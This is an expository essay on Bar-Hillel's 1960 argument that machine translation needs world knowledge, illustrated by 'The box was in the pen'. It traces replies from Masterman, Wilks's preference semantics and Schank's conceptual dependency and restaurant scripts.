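# Bar-Hillel's World-Knowledge Argument and the Replies of Wilks and Schank

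## What did Bar-Hillel argue with "The box was in the pen"?

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that machine translation, in which a computer translates text from one human language into another, could not match the work of a qualified human translator, because choosing the right sense of a word can take knowledge of the world as well as knowledge of a language. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". Researchers in artificial intelligence, chiefly Yorick Wilks and Roger Schank, later built programs to give machines some of that knowledge. Whether those programs answered Bar-Hillel depends on exactly what he claimed.

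Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) taught logic and philosophy of science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The reference entry *Bar-Hillel, Y* lists him among the founders of pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on speakers and situations. Hirst, in *Computational Linguistics*, calls him the first full-time researcher in machine translation, the field he criticised. He took up that post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951 and organised the field's first conference there in June 1952, as Hutchins recounts in *Looking back to 1952*. His opening address, *Mechanical Translation* (1952), asked whether computers could take over work so far reserved for intelligent minds. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the field had grown from about three full-time workers and ten thousand dollars in 1952 to 200 to 250 workers and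 three million dollars in 1958. Enthusiasm was general, and Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, credits him with the first sober assessments of the field's prospects.

Bar-Hillel called the goal he attacked fully automatic high-quality translation, or FAHQT. "Fully automatic" means that nobody edits the text before or after the machine translates it. His standard for "high quality" was the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included, not a "heavenly ideal of perfection". He did not object to less ambitious aims. A machine could produce rough translations by itself, or good ones if a human post-editor corrected the output, and he thought that centres pairing machines with post-editors could be running within three to five years. He complained that researchers had persuaded their sponsors to wait for full automation instead.

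Bar-Hillel pointed to the problem of disambiguation, which comes before translation proper. Many words have several senses and many sentences have several possible structures, and disambiguation means choosing the intended one. A translator into French has to disambiguate the English word *pen*, because *plume* works for a writing pen but not for the enclosure in which a small child plays. The problem would disappear in translation into a language with one word for both objects, but Bar-Hillel thought it extremely unlikely that such a language existed.

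### The argument step by step

Bar-Hillel makes the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), a short appendix to the survey. It opens with a four-sentence story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen", and in the last, John is very happy. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel gives *pen* only two senses, the writing instrument and the playpen.

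1. Anyone with enough English takes *pen* here to mean the playpen, and does so at once.
2. Readers manage this because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen and does not fit into a writing pen. This is world knowledge, a fact about objects and not about English.
3. The dictionaries and programs of the day contained no such facts. Leon Dostert, who led the research at Georgetown University, had listed seven kinds of clue to a word's meaning, and none of them settles this case. The neighbouring words do not settle it either.
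4. To supply what readers know, a designer would have to give the machine "a universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. Bar-Hillel calls this idea "utterly chimerical".
5. The facts that people know are, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody stores all this in memory. People infer it.
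6. One could imagine a machine that made the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a scheme for having it make them when a person would.

A short table of typical sizes would settle the box example, so that sentence alone is weak support for requiring an encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel seems to be thinking of other sentences, which may depend on weight, price, or what children are allowed to touch. He holds that nobody can list in advance which facts a text will require, but he asserts this more than he shows it.

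The infinite number of facts is the lesser obstacle, because a few rules of arithmetic are enough to derive every fact about the number of chairs. The harder problem is Bar-Hillel's condition that the machine should draw its inferences "in the same or similar circumstances" as a person. A reader of the story compares the toy box with the two kinds of pen because the sentence puts the box inside the pen, and does not work out that the box is also larger than a pea. A program that could derive any fact would still need a way to find the relevant one.

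Bar-Hillel knew of at least one proposal in this direction. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs with common sense. Bar-Hillel said in the *Discussion of the Paper* that the proposal belonged in "the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to its unclear philosophical assumptions.

The reader's inference is also only probable. Under ordinary circumstances, Bar-Hillel writes, someone who writes such a sentence "almost certainly" means a playpen, but the paragraph could come from a fairy tale or a dream. A program that never allowed a box to be inside a writing pen would misread such a text. It would need to presume strongly that things are their usual sizes, but let the rest of the text override that presumption.

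Five years later, in a talk printed in Wayne State University's *Proceedings of the Conference on Computer-Related Semantic Analysis* (1965), Bar-Hillel returned to the question of what a dictionary can contain. Anyone who understands "is warmer than" can tell that if the kitchen is warmer than the hall and the hall is warmer than the cellar, the kitchen is warmer than the cellar. Neither the entry for *warm* nor the rules for combining the entries of separate words include this. He concluded that a theory of meaning also needs rules of inference, which take many forms that nobody had yet catalogued. "Is larger than" behaves in the same way, so even comparing the box with the pen requires more than a list of definitions.

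### Why more context is not enough

Most researchers in the 1950s expected the surrounding words to be enough to determine what an ambiguous word meant. The idea went back to Warren Weaver, an American mathematician and science administrator, whose memorandum of July 1949 had launched much of the research. Weaver argued that one can decide a word's meaning without ambiguity by looking at N words on either side of it, if N is large enough, since someone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the correct meaning in a tolerable fraction of cases.

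Bar-Hillel answers that this holds only for the intelligent readers for whom the author wrote the book. By writing "one", Weaver obscures the difference between such a reader and a computer. Authors leave out what they expect their readers to know already, so no book about Little John will mention that playpens are larger than toy boxes. A machine could therefore process the entire book and still lack the fact it needs. Bar-Hillel calls the use of neighbouring words a "very powerful method" but objects to the belief that it is sufficient.

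Bar-Hillel gave a sharper second example, which he had first put in a footnote. Some groups hoped to use a thesaurus, which groups words by topic. *Pen* and *inkstand* both belong under writing, so a program that looks for shared topics will correctly translate *pen* as *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand". It will wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen", because the two sentences contain the same words and a method that goes only by which words occur together has to treat them alike.

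The inkstand is in one respect a better example than the box, because the word *inkstand* suggests a writing pen, which is the wrong sense. The story of Little John contains the words *toy* and *little*, so a program that matched words by topic might choose the playpen because both have to do with children, and get the right answer without knowing anything about sizes.

Structural ambiguity raises the same difficulty. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, a newspaper article for general readers, gives the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A translator into French must decide whether the protons are slow too, because the adjective goes after either "neutrons" alone or the whole pair. An expert in physics can usually tell which the author meant, though not always, as Bar-Hillel admits. A computer without knowledge of physics has to leave the question open or settle it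 by an arbitrary rule. The phrase also reads like ordinary scientific prose, unlike the example of an inkstand in a playpen.

### Impossible, or out of reach for now?

Bar-Hillel states his conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form, often within a page of each other. In the stronger form, no computer could ever do what the reader of the story does. The *Demonstration* says that "no existing or imaginable program" will enable a computer to find the right sense of *pen*, and the appendix closes by placing a few per cent of the work "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". In the main survey, Bar-Hillel claims an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that FAHQT is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In 1962 he predicted that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators. Hirst reads him in this stronger sense.

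The text supports the weaker reading just as well. At the start and end of the appendix, Bar-Hillel says only that FAHQT is a dream that will not come true in the "foreseeable future". He says that he knows of no program that would do the job and that no serious scheme for inference exists "so far". His conclusion to the survey is also limited to the present: "At present no way of constructing machines with such a knowledge is known". He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well, but this leaves open what machines able to learn might do. He sets speculation about them aside in the survey, and in the 1962 article he calls it premature at best.

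The argument supports the weaker reading. Its last premise describes the state of research around 1960, so it can only support a conclusion about what was then in sight. For the strong conclusion, Bar-Hillel needed a reason why no scheme of inference could ever work, and he offers none beyond the remark that a universal encyclopedia is chimerical. He may have used "imaginable" to mean only what he and his colleagues could imagine. A working program would refute the strong claim, whereas the weaker claim was a forecast that applied only for a limited time.

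Bar-Hillel also concedes that he has "no idea" how often such sentences occur. He allows that they may be rare in some scientific texts, and that a whole article may contain none. But as long as they occur at all, he says, anyone who promises translation as good as a human's will have to employ a post-editor.

That does not quite follow from his own definition. If high quality means the average of qualified translators, who also make mistakes, a machine might fail on every sentence like the one about the pen and still match the average by avoiding errors that people make. His better reason for using a post-editor is that readers get no warning when a smooth, grammatical sentence has the wrong meaning, and he feared they would act on it. He thought specialised glossaries made this worse. A Russian word in a chemistry paper nearly always has the same English equivalent, so both the machine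 and the editor miss the rare exception.

Bar-Hillel also rejected the view that the hard cases were a small remainder that a little more effort would clear up. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts that number to about eighty, so the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier writers, because the remaining fifth of the work takes many times as much effort as the first four fifths.

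### What a successful reply would have to do

Bar-Hillel implies fairly definite standards for a reply but never lists them. The program must choose the right sense of "pen" in the inkstand sentence as well as in the box sentence.

The program must also reach the right answer by a general rule. Bar-Hillel expected that someone could always force the right answer by an "ad hoc procedure whose futility would show itself in the next example". A rule that translates *pen* as playpen whenever *box* is the subject of the sentence would be such a procedure. It gives the right translation in the story of Little John but fails when the subject is *inkstand*, and a programmer who extended the rule to inkstands would then have to extend it to cushions.

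The most demanding standard comes from the example of the eight chairs. Nobody can store every fact a text may require, so the program must infer new facts from those it has and draw the relevant inference when it is needed. A system that meets the first two standards with facts prepared for a few sentences has not yet met this one.

### Masterman's reply

Margaret Masterman gave the first detailed answer in May 1959, before the final version of the argument was published. She was responding to an earlier version, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, which Bar-Hillel had included in a report that February with the challenge "I defy any of the MT experts gathered here" to show him wrong. Masterman, a former student of Wittgenstein, directed the Cambridge Language Research Unit. Her group was developing the thesaurus method, so Bar-Hillel's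 inkstand example was aimed at her.

In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) first objects to Bar-Hillel's examples. She says that each is a commonplace sentence with its nouns swapped to make a trick. People ordinarily say that the pen is in the box or in the inkstand. She had looked for such a swap in real texts and found none. She argues that a fair counter-example would have to come from an actual text and not from a logician, least of all one writing in a foreign language. It should come with at least a page of context, and people should be tested on whether they can understand and translate it. It should also expose an inconsistency in the method under attack, since a gap in a thesaurus can be filled.

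She also points out that a thesaurus could have an entry for the word *in*, and that a program could analyse the grammar of the clause along with the topics of its words. This is a good answer to the inkstand example as Bar-Hillel states it, because a program with access to word order could treat the two sentences differently. The program would still need something to connect the order with the right sense of *pen*, either the sizes of the objects or some expectation attached to *in*. Wilks later tried to find the right sense using expectations stored in the meanings of words.

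Masterman thinks the dispute over examples comes from a disagreement about the philosophy of language. She says Bar-Hillel follows the logician Rudolf Carnap in treating English as a calculus, in which any well-formed string counts as a sentence. She prefers to study language as people use it. She argues that in ordinary use, speakers prepare for a new kind of sentence with familiar sentences of the same pattern, so a machine should be able to detect that preparation.

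To show how, Masterman writes the missing context herself. A pompous child psychiatrist is lecturing to parents about a three-year-old named John, who keeps pushing his favourite box under his mother's feet while she carries hot food. His mother puts the box in the play-pen, and some other toys "in the pen" as well. The sentences about Little John follow. John decides that things go in the pen, and his mother soon finds a lamp, the inkstand, the cushions and a tin of detergent there, all swimming in ink. Masterman's program would search this text for its most frequent words and phrases, find "in the pen" among them, and translate it throughout in the sense the thesaurus had correctly given it at its first occurrence.

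The rule carries a sense from one occurrence to the next, so it depends on the program having already got the first one right. That is easy in her passage, because the word *play-pen* comes just before it. Bar-Hillel's story contains neither that word nor any repetition of the phrase, so the rule would not help her program there. The rule can also cause errors. It fixes the sense of *pen* on its own as well as that of the whole phrase, so if John's mother had found a fountain pen among the cushions, the program would have interpreted it as a second playpen.

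Her demand for real text is a stronger objection. If writers usually prepare their readers in the way she describes, sentences that depend on unstated knowledge may be too rare to matter much, and Bar-Hillel had admitted that he did not know how common they were. But he would not have accepted her ban on invented examples. Elsewhere in the survey he defends them as the normal way to test a theory, as in physics, and offers to produce printed Russian sentences that would defeat any program then proposed, though the appendix contains none. Masterman was also defending a more modest goal than the one he attacked, "reasonably idiomatic" translation, which a machine could achieve while still occasionally making errors like translating the "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example as a writing pen.

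### The revision of 1971

By 1971 Bar-Hillel had shifted his emphasis. In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* he reports near-general agreement that good machine translation requires the machine to understand the text "in an appropriate sense". Full understanding includes knowing who wrote the text, for whom, when and where, and what the writer assumed the audience knew. The sizes of boxes would be one small part of that assumed knowledge. No adequate theory of these matters existed, and he did not expect one soon. He judged that the attempt to equal a good human translator had led to a dead end, and he recommended research on human-machine partnerships and on low-quality automatic output.

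Bar-Hillel later mostly stopped calling fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) impossible. Lehmann and Stachowitz report in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that, at a conference held for a feasibility study of FAHQT, he proposed giving up full automation "for the time being" but still recommended further research on it.

He also withdrew part of his definition. He writes that he had used the term "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that is good enough for one reader in one situation may be useless to another reader, or to the same reader on another day. The user is "the first and final judge" and has to decide how much quality to trade for speed. In 1960 he had treated a single sentence about a playpen as enough to rank a machine below a human translator. On his revised view, whether such a failure is enough depends on who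 is reading the translation and what they need it for.

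## Could Wilks's preference semantics resolve the sentence without an encyclopedia?

Margaret Masterman taught Yorick Wilks philosophy at Cambridge and hired him for her research unit in 1962 (Tait, Gaizauskas and Bontcheva, *Obituary*, 2023). By the early 1970s he was at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where he built a program that translated English paragraphs into French. He chose translation partly because anyone who knows French can judge the output without understanding how the program works.

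At first Wilks doubted that translation needed much knowledge of the world. In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Machine Translation* (1972), he put the burden of proof on those who thought it did. Their favourite example was a city council that refuses some women a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they were communists". Most readers take "they" to mean the council in the first case and the women in the second. Wilks replied that the reading depends on whether the council sits in Washington or Peking, and that an intelligent program might be right to leave such a pronoun undecided. Within a few years, he had given his own program rules about how the world usually works.

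### How the program chose between readings

Wilks's method, preference semantics, picks the reading of a sentence that satisfies the most expectations stated in the meanings of its words. *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* (Wilks 1975) describes the working version, which builds all its word meanings from 70 semantic primitives. Some stand for kinds of thing, such as MAN for a human being, THING for a physical object and STUFF for a substance. Others stand for actions, such as CAUSE, or for roles, such as SUBJ for whoever performs an action and OBJE for whatever undergoes it.

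Each sense of a word has a formula made from these primitives. The formula for the verb *drink* breaks down as follows.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(*ANI SUBJ)` | the drinker is normally animate |
| `((FLOW STUFF) OBJE)` | what is drunk is normally a substance that flows |
| `(SELF IN)` | it ends up inside the drinker |
| `((*ANI (THRU PART)) TO)` | it goes in by an opening in an animate body, the mouth |
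| `(BE CAUSE)` | the action causes something to be somewhere |

The last primitive, CAUSE, is the "head" of the formula and gives the word's broadest category. Wilks refused to add a primitive for *mouth* because he thought it irresponsible to turn every awkward word into a new primitive.

The program cuts a text into clauses and phrases and looks for a template, a pattern of agent, action and object, in each. It begins with the heads alone. In "Small men sometimes father big sons", the noun *father* has the head MAN and yields no sensible pattern. The verb has the head CAUSE, which gives MAN CAUSE MAN, meaning that one human causes another to exist. The program therefore takes *father* as a verb, without using a separate grammar.

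Often two templates survive. In "The big policeman interrogated the crook", *crook* could mean a criminal or a shepherd's stick, and the program has patterns for both. It then counts the expectations each reading satisfies. *Big* normally applies to a physical object and *interrogate* normally has a human agent, and both readings satisfy these expectations. But *interrogate* also normally has a human object, and only the criminal is human, so the program chooses that reading because it satisfies one more expectation.

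An expectation, unlike a requirement, can go unmet without the program rejecting the sentence. The subject of *drinks* is expected to be animate. The car in "My car drinks gasoline" is not, but no other reading of *car* competes with this one, so the program accepts the sentence. The kind of rules that the linguists Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor had proposed would reject it. Wilks thought rejecting it was absurd, since people say such things all the time.

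Accepting odd readings is not enough to handle Bar-Hillel's fairy tale, though. Even if a tiny box is inside a writing pen, a program that counts the expectations each reading meets will still choose the playpen unless something else in the tale supports the writing-pen reading.

The program had a vocabulary of about 600 words. In one sample, John drinks wine out of a glass, drinks out of despair and throws the glasses out of the window. The program produced "dans un verre", "par désespoir" and "par la fenêtre", all good choices, since "out of" has no single French equivalent. The 1975 paper gives no success rate and no test on text that Wilks had not prepared for. Spärck Jones, a computer scientist who had also worked in Masterman's unit, calls the vocabulary "far from negligible for the time" in the retrospective *Semantic primitives* (2007), and notes that Wilks himself recognised how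 modest his testing was. The limited testing is awkward for Wilks, who held in *Methodology in AI and Natural Language Understanding* that the only ultimate test of such a system is whether it succeeds at a task.

### The soldiers and the women

Counting expectations could not resolve some sentences. Wilks's main example was "The soldiers fired at the women, and we saw several of them fall." French has different pronouns for a group of men and a group of women, so a translator must know who fell. Soldiers and women can fall equally easily, and the formula for *fall* does not distinguish between them.

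Here the program uses what Wilks called common sense inference rules. The formula for *fire at* includes the aim of striking a target, from which the program derives that the soldiers strike the women. It then applies the rule that if something strikes an animate being, that being falls. The result matches the unfinished statement "X falls", so X is the women. A longer chain might lead to the soldiers, since people who shoot often get shot at, but the program prefers the shortest chain.

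The rule is not universally true, since people who are hit sometimes stay on their feet. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, Wilks (1974) contrasts it with the rules in Terry Winograd's program, which conversed about a simulated table of toy blocks. If gravity were added to that closed world, an unsupported block would have to fall. Ordinary language has "no logical 'have to's'", yet the meaning of the pronoun is perfectly definite. Wilks's program could keep the rule and also represent a story in which someone is struck and does not fall. He also thought that the preferred reading ought to change if a further sentence reported that hardly a soldier was left standing.

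This is Wilks's most direct response to Bar-Hillel's hardest demand, that a machine should draw an inference when a person would. The program applies its inference rules only when a pronoun remains unresolved, and it stops at the shortest chain of inferences that resolves it. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that nobody had a serious scheme for doing this, but Wilks had developed one by the mid-1970s.

It is unclear how well the program would have worked with many more rules. *An Intelligent Analyser and Generator for Natural Language* (Wilks and Herskovits 1977), an earlier account of the program presented in 1973, describes the inference rules as "very few". A program with so few rules has little opportunity to pick an irrelevant one. If the sentence about the soldiers ended with "several of them reload", the program would also need a different rule, about people who fire guns. Wilks expected the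 set of rules to stay small because each rule was general, but he never built a set large enough to test this.

### The 1978 solution to "The box was in the pen"

Wilks took up Bar-Hillel's own sentence in 1978. In *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence* (1979), he introduces the attempt with the words "We might even attempt to apply this method".

1. *Pen* has two formulas. The one for a playpen gives a child as its normal contents, and the one for a writing pen gives a liquid.
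2. The program cuts the sentence before *in*, which leaves "The box is" and "in the pen". Each piece gets a template with a gap in it. The second piece gets two, one for each sense of *pen*.
3. A further pattern, which Wilks calls a paraplate, identifies this *in* as the *in* of containment, as opposed to the one in "in five minutes". It joins the pieces and puts the box into the gap. Two candidates remain: box in playpen, and box in writing pen.
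4. An inference rule states that if X wraps Y, then Y is in X. This connects what the formulas give as the normal contents of each pen with what the sentence puts there.
5. The head of *box* is THING, that of *child* is MAN and that of *liquid* is STUFF. Humans are physical objects and so are boxes, but liquids are not. The box is therefore a better match for the playpen's normal contents than for the writing pen's.
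6. The playpen reading satisfies more expectations, and the program discards the other.

The method interprets the inkstand sentence correctly for the same reason. An inkstand is a physical object, and the method ignores the fact that inkstands and writing pens belong to the same topic. It also reads "pen" as a playpen when the object is a cushion or a lamp. Wilks stresses that he added no special rule for the example, since his system already uses preference and inference rules in the same way elsewhere. On these sentences, he meets Bar-Hillel's first demand, and he can reasonably claim to meet the second, that the rule should not be ad hoc.

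A computer probably never carried out these steps. The formulas for *pen* contain ordinary words as well as primitives, which Wilks allowed only in a revision made after the 1975 program. He presents the case as a worked application and reports no output. Spärck Jones notes that another of his extensions from the same year was not implemented.

Step 5 also fits badly with the rest of the method. The playpen's formula specifies a child, whose head is MAN, but a box is only a THING. Wilks treats this as satisfactory because humans are a kind of thing, but it does not follow that a thing will do where a human is expected. If it did, the shepherd's stick would satisfy the expectation that people interrogate humans, and the policeman example would end in a tie.

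Fass and Wilks make the difficulty plainer in a later paper, *Preference Semantics, Ill-Formedness, and Metaphor* (1983), where they write that an expectation is either satisfied or violated and "cannot be partially satisfied". They also hold that simple nouns such as *table* and *car* carry no such expectations at the top level of their formulas. By those rules, neither sense of *pen* has such an expectation for *box* to satisfy, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

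The solution can be repaired in either of two ways, though Wilks states neither. The 1975 system already had a class of physical objects that included humans and excluded substances, so he could have given that class as the playpen's normal contents. Alternatively, he could have used closeness of match to break the tie when neither reading fits exactly. Either change would give the correct reading of the box sentence without changing the result for the policeman example.

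### Trying the rule on other sentences

Suppose the rule works as Wilks intended. *Pen* then means a playpen if the thing inside is solid and a writing pen if it is liquid. The last three sentences in the table are new, not from Wilks or Bar-Hillel. *Spring* here means a metal coil, and a child has spilt the milk in the playpen.

| Sentence | Reading the rule selects | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
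| The box was in the pen | playpen | playpen |
| The inkstand was in the pen | playpen | playpen |
| The ink was in the pen | writing pen | writing pen |
| The spring was in the pen | playpen | writing pen |
| The milk was in the pen | writing pen | playpen |

The printed rule by itself gets the last two wrong, though the surrounding text might correct them if other words in it satisfied enough expectations under the right reading. The rule also depends on Bar-Hillel's simplification that *pen* has only two senses. A farmer's pen normally contains animals, which are also physical objects, so a box fits it as well as it fits a playpen.

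Wilks's method does not use size, which Bar-Hillel thought decisive. Under his rule, "pen" means a playpen because a box is solid, and it would also mean a playpen if the object were a pin or a grand piano. The rule gives the right answer for the box because most solid things that people mention are too big for a writing pen.

Wilks considered ranking objects by size from one to ten, with writing pens at 2, boxes at 4 and playpens at 5, and comparing the numbers, but he rejected the idea as ad hoc. The charge is not very convincing, because a table of sizes would help with any sentence that puts one object inside another, while the entry for playpens helps only with playpens. There are better objections to the table. Boxes range from matchboxes to shipping crates, so a single number for *box* means little. Sizes would also not settle the sentence about the spring, since a spring fits into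 either kind of pen. Readers understand that sentence because they know that many pens have springs as parts.

Wilks would not have accepted a handful of awkward sentences as a refutation. In his paper on methodology he gives one that his own program would misread: "He licked the gun all over and the stock tasted good". The program would take *stock* to be soup, because people normally taste food. He thought that ingenious people could find such cases for any set of rules, and that the rules could survive them, as a definition of fish survives the discovery of a whale. A system needs some way to notice a misunderstanding and recover from it, as people do.

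This is a fair defence of preference semantics as engineering, since a method can be useful and still make mistakes. But a spring in a pen is an easy example to think of, and Wilks concedes that there will always be another such example. That mattered less to him than to Bar-Hillel because he wanted a system that covered many cases and could be improved.

### Word meaning or world knowledge?

Wilks seems to have interpreted *pen* as a playpen in "The box was in the pen" without an encyclopedia, using only the word's meaning. Whether he did depends on whether the statement that playpens normally contain children counts as part of that meaning or as encyclopedic knowledge.

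In 1975 Wilks distinguished explaining what a word means from knowing facts about the thing it names. His formulas were meant to express only the meaning, roughly what a reasonable dictionary would contain. By that test the statement counts as meaning, since a dictionary would hardly define *playpen* without mentioning children. The rule about people falling when struck counted as factual knowledge, and Wilks acknowledged that the program needed information beyond the meanings of the words.

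By 1978 Wilks had nearly given up the distinction between word meaning and knowledge of the world. His example was "He paddled down the river in a canoe", where a program must work out that the river is not in the canoe. A linguist might say that going on rivers is part of what *canoe* means, and a researcher in artificial intelligence might call it a fact about canoes. Wilks wrote that there is "probably no clear philosophical distinction" between the two views, though they lead to different programs. Fass and Wilks later went further, saying that whether "The car drank gasoline" is well formed depends on what one believes about cars. Hobbs (2023), in *Word Meaning and World Knowledge*, likewise holds that an account of word meaning should in part link words to theories of the world.

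Whether the missing information is labeled dictionary or encyclopedia knowledge matters less to Bar-Hillel's argument than it might seem, because someone has to supply it either way. But the label does affect the size of the job. If everything a translator needs could go into dictionary entries, the work would be long but finite, whereas Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia had no limit.

Wilks's own work suggests that dictionary entries were not enough. His formulas could be too general to tell related words apart, and many weapons would share one formula. So in 1978 he proposed adding pseudo-texts, stored descriptions of things such as guns and cars that were in effect encyclopedia entries. The one for *car* would record that cars use gasoline, which would let a program interpret a car drinking gasoline as using it. The dictionary itself was also hard to build. Spärck Jones recalls that entries in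 Wilks's style were so difficult to write that one later project radically simplified the formulas, and in the 1980s Wilks himself turned to extracting entries automatically from published dictionaries.

Bar-Hillel's other example, "slow neutrons and protons", shows how easily a dictionary entry can hide a missing fact. Wilks claimed that systems like his would have "no difficulty" with the phrase, because one could record that only one of the two particles is potentially slow. If Bar-Hillel called this ad hoc, Wilks would ask how he knew that people do not store the same thing. But protons can be slow too. An entry that denied this would make the system read the phrase the same way in every paper, including papers where "slow" applies to both particles.

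Wilks thought Bar-Hillel was "wrong" about everyday knowledge, because programs could use it, but "surely right" that nobody could capture all the knowledge in the universe. Wilks's objection holds against Bar-Hillel's most sweeping statement, made in 1962, that "no counterpart" of a reader's background knowledge "could possibly stand at the disposal of computers". A computer at Stanford had since used a rule about falling to choose a French pronoun. The objection does not refute Bar-Hillel's more careful claim that no known method would supply such knowledge wherever a text needed it. Wilks did not think translation had to wait for such a method. He believed that a few general principles could relieve the most pressing problems of machine translation.

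## Could Schank's conceptual dependency and scripts supply the missing knowledge?

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, agreed with Bar-Hillel that a machine could translate well only if it had formalised human knowledge and could in some sense understand the text. But according to Wilks, Bar-Hillel thought his argument showed that high-quality machine translation was impossible, while Minsky thought it defined the task and that researchers should get on with it.

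One way to make the task manageable was to limit the subject matter. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, calls it folly to try to give a program everything a person knows. His blocks program needed information only about the blocks on its table, and it could resolve an ambiguous command by checking where they were.

In 1975 Minsky proposed the frame to help programs cope with ordinary situations. A frame is a stored description of a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details of each case. Wilks illustrates the idea with a shopper who puts soap in his basket and chocolate in his pocket, then blushes at the cash desk and says "I didn't mean to take it". To translate this into a language with grammatical gender, a program may have to identify "it" as the chocolate. A rule that shoppers put goods into containers does not help,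 because a pocket is also a container. The program needs the more specific fact that shoppers do not normally put goods in their pockets, which a supermarket frame could include.

Frames also seemed to offer a way to find the relevant fact, which was Bar-Hillel's harder problem. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, take an example from Eugene Charniak's work on children's stories. Janet decides to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny warns her that Jack has a top and "will make you take it back", where "it" means the new top. A program could work out what "it" means from general rules about shops and unused goods, but it would first have to find those rules among a very large number of others. A frame for birthday presents would already have a slot for a present that might go back to the shop.

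### How conceptual dependency represents a sentence

Conceptual dependency was Roger Schank's attempt at a language-free way to represent meaning. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalls reasoning that the mind must have one, because people translate easily between languages and in a sense think in none of them. At first, conceptual dependency consisted largely of English words joined by arrows. Schank began to replace the verbs with a few primitive actions after he saw that "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" all involve a transfer.

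The sentence "John asked the waitress for a hamburger", which is not one of Schank's own, shows how four of these actions work together.

| Primitive action | Meaning | Part in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MTRANS | transfer of information | John tells the waitress what he wants |
| ATRANS | transfer of possession | He wants her to give him a hamburger |
| PTRANS | movement of an object or person | She will have to carry it to him |
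| INGEST | taking something into the body | He presumably wants to eat it |

The sentence expresses only the first two. A program can infer the others from what makes a transfer possible and what people usually do with food. Each action also has slots. A transfer needs a giver, a recipient and an object, so the representation of "I want money" includes an unknown giver whom the sentence doesn't mention.

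Expectations about these slots help choose the senses of words. Goldstein and Papert describe a parser by Christopher Riesbeck that attached a procedure to each word, with expectations about the words around it. The parser was part of MARGIE, a program that paraphrased sentences and drew conclusions from them. MARGIE represented "John gave Mary a beating" as John moving his hand, not as John transferring a possession. This is disambiguation, but it goes little further than Wilks's preference semantics, since a dictionary could record that a beating is not something people own.

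Schank also considered sentences that require more than dictionary knowledge. "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" look alike grammatically, but the nose is part of Fred and the park is where the blow happened. To tell them apart, a program needs to know where a person can be. *A Conceptual Dependency Parser for Natural Language* (Schank and Tesler, 1969) describes an early parser that had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and checked every possible link between concepts against its "own knowledge of the world". The knowledge Schank used in this period consisted of simple rules, such as that animals can eat and planes can fly.

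In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Schank writes that researchers had known for some time that "the eventual limit" on their work would be their ability to characterise world knowledge. Bar-Hillel had argued much the same about translation, but Schank's paper does not mention him. Wilks presented work of this kind as an attempt to respond to Bar-Hillel's challenge.

### The restaurant script

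Schank first tried to connect the sentences of a story by cause and effect. An action results in a state, and that state makes another action possible. The method failed on familiar situations, because entering a restaurant does not by itself lead to ordering or paying. Speakers leave out the steps in between because they expect listeners to know them. In his 1980 account, Schank says that inferring this chain "bit by bit is impossible", so a program must have the whole sequence ready.

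Schank called the stored sequence a script, his version of a frame. He sketched one for a restaurant from the customer's point of view, with the waitress, the chef and the cashier as the other roles.

| Scene | Main events |
|---|---|
| Entering | The customer goes in (PTRANS), finds a table and sits down |
| Ordering | The customer receives a menu (ATRANS), reads it, chooses and tells the waitress (MTRANS) |
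| Eating | The customer receives the food (ATRANS) and eats it (INGEST) |
| Exiting | The customer asks for the check (MTRANS), tips the waitress and pays the cashier (both ATRANS), and leaves (PTRANS) |

Only eating and paying are essential. The other events can vary, as they do in a cafeteria where customers pick up their own food. A set of headers determines when a program should use the script, including words such as "restaurant" and "diner" and states such as hunger. The word "restaurant" counts only in connection with getting fed, so a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not call up the script.

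In one of Schank's examples, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The finished representation includes John sitting down, which the story omits. The restaurant script also explains why the story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her. The script doesn't cover the complaint, which needs its own smaller script.

Scripts partly meet Bar-Hillel's demand that a machine draw an inference when a person would. The designer decides beforehand which inferences belong to a meal in a restaurant, so the program does not have to search through everything it could infer about the customer. But the designer has to do this separately for every kind of situation.

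A script can also determine which sense of a word is meant, as Wilks explains with "John ordered an omelette". German uses *bestellen* for ordering food and *befehlen* for ordering people about. The restaurant script associates the customer's message to the waitress only with the food sense, so a program already using the script doesn't have to choose between the two.

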